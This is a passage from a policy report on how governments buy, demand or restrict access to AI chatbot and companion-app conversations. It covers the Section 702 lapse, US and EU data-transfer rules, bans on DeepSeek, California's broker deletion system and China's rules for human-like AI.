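One of the ban's exceptions could be large. An agency may buy a data set that mixes Americans with foreigners if it cannot reasonably separate them beforehand. It must then delete the Americans' records and design its searches to leave them out. A police agency could therefore still buy ten million people's chats as long as it searched only the foreigners'. The ban covers only data obtained "in exchange for anything of value", so it would not affect a company that reports a user to the authorities without getting anything in return, as OpenAI did with the Russian influence operators.

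Federal police would need a warrant for "search and chatbot records" under a bill described in *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. That would settle by statute a question courts have not yet decided. A separate title would prohibit intelligence agencies from acquiring Americans' data. Other sections would repeal the 2024 definition that probably brings inference providers under Section 702, and let companies report national security demands in narrower ranges than "0 to 249".

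Without a law in force, there is no effect to measure. The clearest recent change in an agency's buying came from political pressure, when ATF dropped Webloc after two members of Congress questioned its searches.

### The fight over Section 702

Campaigners have tried for years to attach these limits to the renewal of Section 702, the one surveillance law that Congress must regularly revisit. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal with new oversight provisions and criminal penalties for abuse, but no warrant requirement. The Senate did not take up the bill, and the two chambers instead agreed to a 45-day extension, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House then voted against a further extension, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*.

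Section 702 of FISA was automatically repealed on 12 June, along with the rest of its title. Collection continues because existing orders remain valid until they expire, on 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. A chat company that had received a directive could not simply stop complying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) cites a 2008 ruling in which the FISA court enforced a directive issued under an earlier law that had since expired.

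The government wants Congress to restore the section before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants the section renewed before the handover because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. Senator Wyden opposes renewing it now without major reforms, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

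More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the section to the defence act at the last stage. They also asked for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying data from brokers. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treated it as open.

All sides are arguing mainly about Americans. A warrant rule would apply when an official wants to read an American's messages that have already been collected, so it would do nothing for the woman with the companion app in Scotland. The lapse could help her more, because if Congress passed nothing, the agencies would generally need an individual order to get her chats from an American company. They would have to show a judge probable cause to believe that she was an agent of a foreign power. Working at an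 allied navy's base might or might not meet that standard, but a judge would consider her case, which none does now.

Even that protection might not last. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could not easily compel a company to cooperate, but agencies already collect a great deal abroad under presidential authority.

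Some evidence suggests that rules on searching work. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau tightened its approval procedures. Congress wrote those procedures into law in 2024. The 2025 figure was up from 5,518 the year before. These figures count searches, so they don't measure how many foreigners' conversations the agencies collect.

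### Sales to foreign states

In the United States, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect in June 2024, bars data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if people or firms based in those countries own at least 20% of it. The law that forced TikTok's sale uses the same threshold, and ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake.

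The other is a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, in force since April 2025. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to those four countries and counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It restricts data dealings with companies based there, companies at least half owned by them, and people who live there or work for them. The rule bans some dealings outright, chiefly sales and licences of data. Others, such as hiring a Chinese supplier or employee who will have access to the data, are allowed if the American company follows security requirements from the cybersecurity agency CISA.

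The rule applies only when the data covers more than a certain number of Americans, counted over the previous twelve months. Smaller sales are generally legal, but there is no minimum for data marketed as concerning US government staff or for location data from around listed government sites. The same limits apply even if the seller has encrypted the data or removed the names.

The rule also tries to stop resale. An American company that sells bulk data to a foreign buyer outside the countries of concern must include a contract term forbidding the buyer to pass the data on to one of those countries. An intelligence service's front company in Cyprus could sign that contract and ignore it. A front company registered in Delaware would be an American buyer, so the seller would not need the term.

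### A companion app with 50,000 American users

Suppose a companion app has 50,000 users in the United States and a parent company in Shanghai. An American subsidiary runs the app and gives the parent a copy of the user database. Over the past year, 15,000 users have told their character about a symptom, diagnosis or medicine, 6,000 have let the app read their phone's precise location, and 4,000 have paid by card.

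| Data in the database | The rule applies above | Number in the example | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome data | 100 people | 0 | No |
| Voiceprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | 0 (the app keeps recordings but makes no voiceprints) | No |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices | 6,000 | Yes |
| Health data | 10,000 people | 15,000 | Yes |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | 4,000 | No |
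| Linked identifiers, such as an email address with an advertising identifier | 100,000 people | 50,000 | No |

When a data set combines several categories, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The location records therefore bring the linked database under the rule, including the identifiers, which would not meet their own threshold. If the app collected no precise location, the rule would apply only once more than one user in five had mentioned their health.

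The rule has no separate category for chat text, so coverage depends on what a message contains. A message about sleeping pills is health data, because the definition includes symptoms, psychological history and the use of medicines. A message about an affair or a grudge against a manager is normally not covered, although it might be more useful to an intelligence recruiter. The rule also excludes personal communications and expressive material such as publications, so a company could argue that it excludes all chatbot conversations. No court has settled that question, and the argument looks weak for a database that a company sells or licenses in bulk.

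The subsidiary could not license the database to its parent for training models. The rule gives a similar example of a prohibited deal, in which an American company licenses its self-driving cars' locations to a parent in a country of concern. But the parent's engineers could maintain the app under a service contract if the subsidiary met CISA's requirements, which aim to stop them from seeing the data in usable form.

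The rule's ban on data sales does not apply when the recipient collects the data directly from the people it describes. If the app had no American subsidiary and users downloaded it from a subsidiary in Singapore, as Talkie's users do, they would be sending their messages straight to a Chinese-owned company, and no American company would be selling anything. The ban would not apply whether the app had 50,000 users or 50 million.

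The 2024 Act covers a wide range of data but binds only data brokers, which it defines as companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. It applies however few people's data is involved, and its list of sensitive data includes private communications such as emails, texts and direct messages, as well as information about sexual behaviour and private recordings. Chat text would very probably qualify, though a company might argue that a message to a machine is not a communication. But the companion app collected its users' messages itself, so it could send them to Shanghai without breaking this law.

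Both measures work better against the trade in copied data. A broker that bought chats from a browser extension's owner could not legally sell them to a Chinese company, no matter how few people the chats came from. The Justice Department's rule also applies to an American app that knowingly includes a tracker or SDK that sends a company in China enough sensitive data to meet the rule's threshold.

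Enforcement has been slow. Until July 2025, the Justice Department's policy was not to prioritize civil enforcement against companies that were trying in good faith to comply. In January 2025 EPIC and an Irish campaign group complained to the FTC that Google's ad auctions broke the 2024 Act by sending Americans' data to Chinese companies. In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, some of which had apparently offered information on who serves in the armed forces.

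The most relevant penalty came under an older law on children's privacy. In September 2025 the US government sued Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots. Apitor's app contained another Chinese company's SDK, which collected children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the government suspended it because the company could not pay. The case shows that American agencies can act against an app that collects data directly if some other law forbids the collection.

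The best evidence on whether sales have stopped comes from California's register of brokers. Some registered brokers disclosed in 2026 that they had sold personal information to foreign adversaries the previous year, when the 2024 Act was already in force. The form covers all personal information, so these sales may have involved data that the Act does not list, but they show that the trade with those buyers had not ended. Repeating the Duke researchers' purchases would be a better test and would cost little.

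### Bans on devices, apps and models

Governments have mostly responded to Chinese chat assistants by banning them from official equipment. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan issued similar bans for government bodies within days. The Czech Republic followed in July. The US defence act passed in December 2025 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, including models that DeepSeek developed but does not run itself.

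A device ban prevents officials from pasting memos into DeepSeek on their work devices, but it has no effect on their personal phones, where people are more likely to keep a companion app. No government has published figures on how many staff used DeepSeek before or after a ban, so the effect even on official devices is unknown. These bans can also end quickly, as the US ban on TikTok on federal devices did.

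Data protection regulators have had more visible results. South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app, and the suspension ended with DeepSeek promising to stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine. In Italy, the app disappeared from app stores a day after the regulator asked DeepSeek for information and before it issued its order. DeepSeek's models remained available there through other companies.

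Whether any of these bans protects conversations depends on who runs the model, as a user can reach the same one in three ways.

| Measure | Chinese company's own app | American app running the Chinese model on American servers | American app forwarding requests to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the app on official devices | Stops official use | No effect | No effect |
| National block on the app | Stops most new users | No effect | No effect |
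| Ban on Chinese models in government systems | Stops official use | Stops official use, though the text was not going to China | Stops official use if the agency knows about it |
| Disclosure of the model's developer | Users probably know already | Warns users of a transfer that is not happening | Warns users, in the same words |
| Label giving the app's country | Helps if it names the parent company | Shows "United States" | Shows "United States" |

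American companies that resold MiniMax's models, as in the last column, passed customers' requests to MiniMax, and neither a device ban nor a block on Chinese apps would have stopped this. In the middle column, a ban removes a product whose conversations stay in the United States, so protecting conversations is not a reason for it. There may be other reasons, such as hidden behaviour in the model.

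### Disclosure and labels

American policy has been shifting its focus from apps to models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published an investigation into Chinese open-weight models in American products. They found that companies already use the models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three briefed the investigators, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models. One group of the committees' recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". Lawmakers have also urged limits on Chinese models in federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns after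 US probe* (2026).

Two proposals would make companies disclose Chinese AI to the public. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended mandatory disclosure of Chinese AI in products and services sold in the United States, webindia123 reported. This was one of 30 recommendations in the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November. The same day, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites. Three people described the idea as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether it had much support.

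Such a notice would tell an Airbnb customer that Alibaba's model Qwen answers her questions, but not whether Alibaba receives them. A more useful notice would name every company that receives readable text, including firms that forward requests, and the country whose authorities can give each company orders. Even an honest notice could have been wrong, since Novita blamed a routing fault for some of what it sent to MiniMax.

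Labels in app stores have a similar weakness. EU law already requires app stores to show the name and address of businesses that sell through them, but for Talkie those details would point to Singapore, not Shanghai. App stores could ask for the ultimate owner instead, although an owner could hide behind a fund. No country has introduced origin labels for companion apps, so there is no evidence about whether users would notice them or choose differently. Interviews with Replika users suggest that labels might have little effect, since people worried about photos and names but still typed freely.

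### European rules on transfers

European law restricts what personal data a company may collect and where it may send it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data may leave the European Economic Area if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Otherwise, the exporter usually has to sign standard contract terms with the recipient and check that the recipient's local law does not override them. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so a company that sends data there must show that China's intelligence and security laws won't override the contract, which is very hard to do.

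The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. It counted remote access by engineers in China as a transfer, even when the data was stored elsewhere. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers, but an Irish court put that order on hold while the company appeals. TikTok has committed €12 billion to a programme that stores European users' data in Europe and has an outside security firm monitor access. The rules probably contributed to that decision, as did the threat of an outright ban.

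The European rules have the same gap as the American ones. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a user who gives data directly to a company abroad is not making a "transfer", because only a company can be an exporter. Berlin's commissioner nonetheless relied on the transfer rules when she reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google. Her position is easier to defend for data that DeepSeek passes to other Chinese firms, as it did with Volcano Engine, than for messages that users send to DeepSeek.

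The rest of the GDPR still applies to a foreign company that offers its service to people in Europe. The company needs a legal basis for collecting data, must explain what it does with the data and must delete it on request. Italy's regulator enforced these duties against the companion app Replika, blocking it in February 2023 and fining its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025 for failings that included an inadequate legal basis, an unclear privacy policy and poor age checks. Fines can be hard to collect from a company with no European office, and DeepSeek at first denied that European law applied to it.

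European law makes it easier to send data to American companies than to Chinese ones. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an earlier agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. The Commission approved a replacement in 2023, after President Biden limited what the agencies could do with Europeans' data and set up a body to hear complaints. A lower EU court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed. Britain has joined the arrangement, so the conversations of the woman in Scotland can legally go to a certified American company. European law treats the United States as safe and China as unsafe, though American agencies can also order companies to hand over Europeans' chats.

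### California's deletion system

In January 2026, California opened a website where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their personal information with a single request. Since August, brokers have had to check the list of requests at least every 45 days. A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 per person per day, so ignoring 1,000 people for 30 days would cost $6 million. Independent audits of brokers do not begin until 2028.

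The system should limit what governments can buy, but only in part. The California law defines a broker as a company that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, so Character.AI and OpenAI would not count when handling their own users' conversations. Brokers match requests by details such as name, email address, phone number and advertising identifier. This matching works for location records, which include the advertising identifier, but it would probably miss the database of chats that Dryburgh searched, which listed users by code.

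The state's privacy agency has brought several cases against brokers that failed to register. In one, announced in January 2026, it fined the Texas company Datamasters $45,000 and ordered it to stop selling Californians' information. Datamasters had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction. The order is direct evidence that the law can remove a seller from the market, though a broker abroad could ignore the agency more easily. Deletions have been compulsory for only four months, too short a time to tell whether less data is on sale.

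The United States has no federal equivalent. The Congressional Research Service describes bills in this Congress that would limit how companions process user data, but most proposals concern safety measures such as age checks, reminders that the character is not human, and links to crisis services.

### China's rules for human-like AI

China regulates companion apps more closely than the United States or Europe do. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and companies had to comply with the final version by 15 July 2026. The rules require providers to reduce emotional dependency, protect children and step in when a user talks about self-harm. National security is one of their stated aims, according to FDD.

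The draft would also have required providers to encrypt users' conversations, control access to them, let users delete them, and get separate consent before training on them. Providers would have needed the user's clear agreement to share conversations with a third party. Any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have had to undergo a security assessment. On paper, these rules are stricter about chat logs than any American federal law.

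But the draft banned sharing except where the law provides otherwise, and China's intelligence and data security laws do. The rules therefore limit what companies do with conversations but don't change the state's access to them. Officials might even learn more from a security assessment about what data each company holds.

The rules have certainly led to product changes at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but there is no public evidence about whether companies now store less of what users type. The rules apply only to services offered within China, so a Chinese company could give users in Shanghai the right to delete their chats and withhold it from users in Texas, where no federal law would require it.
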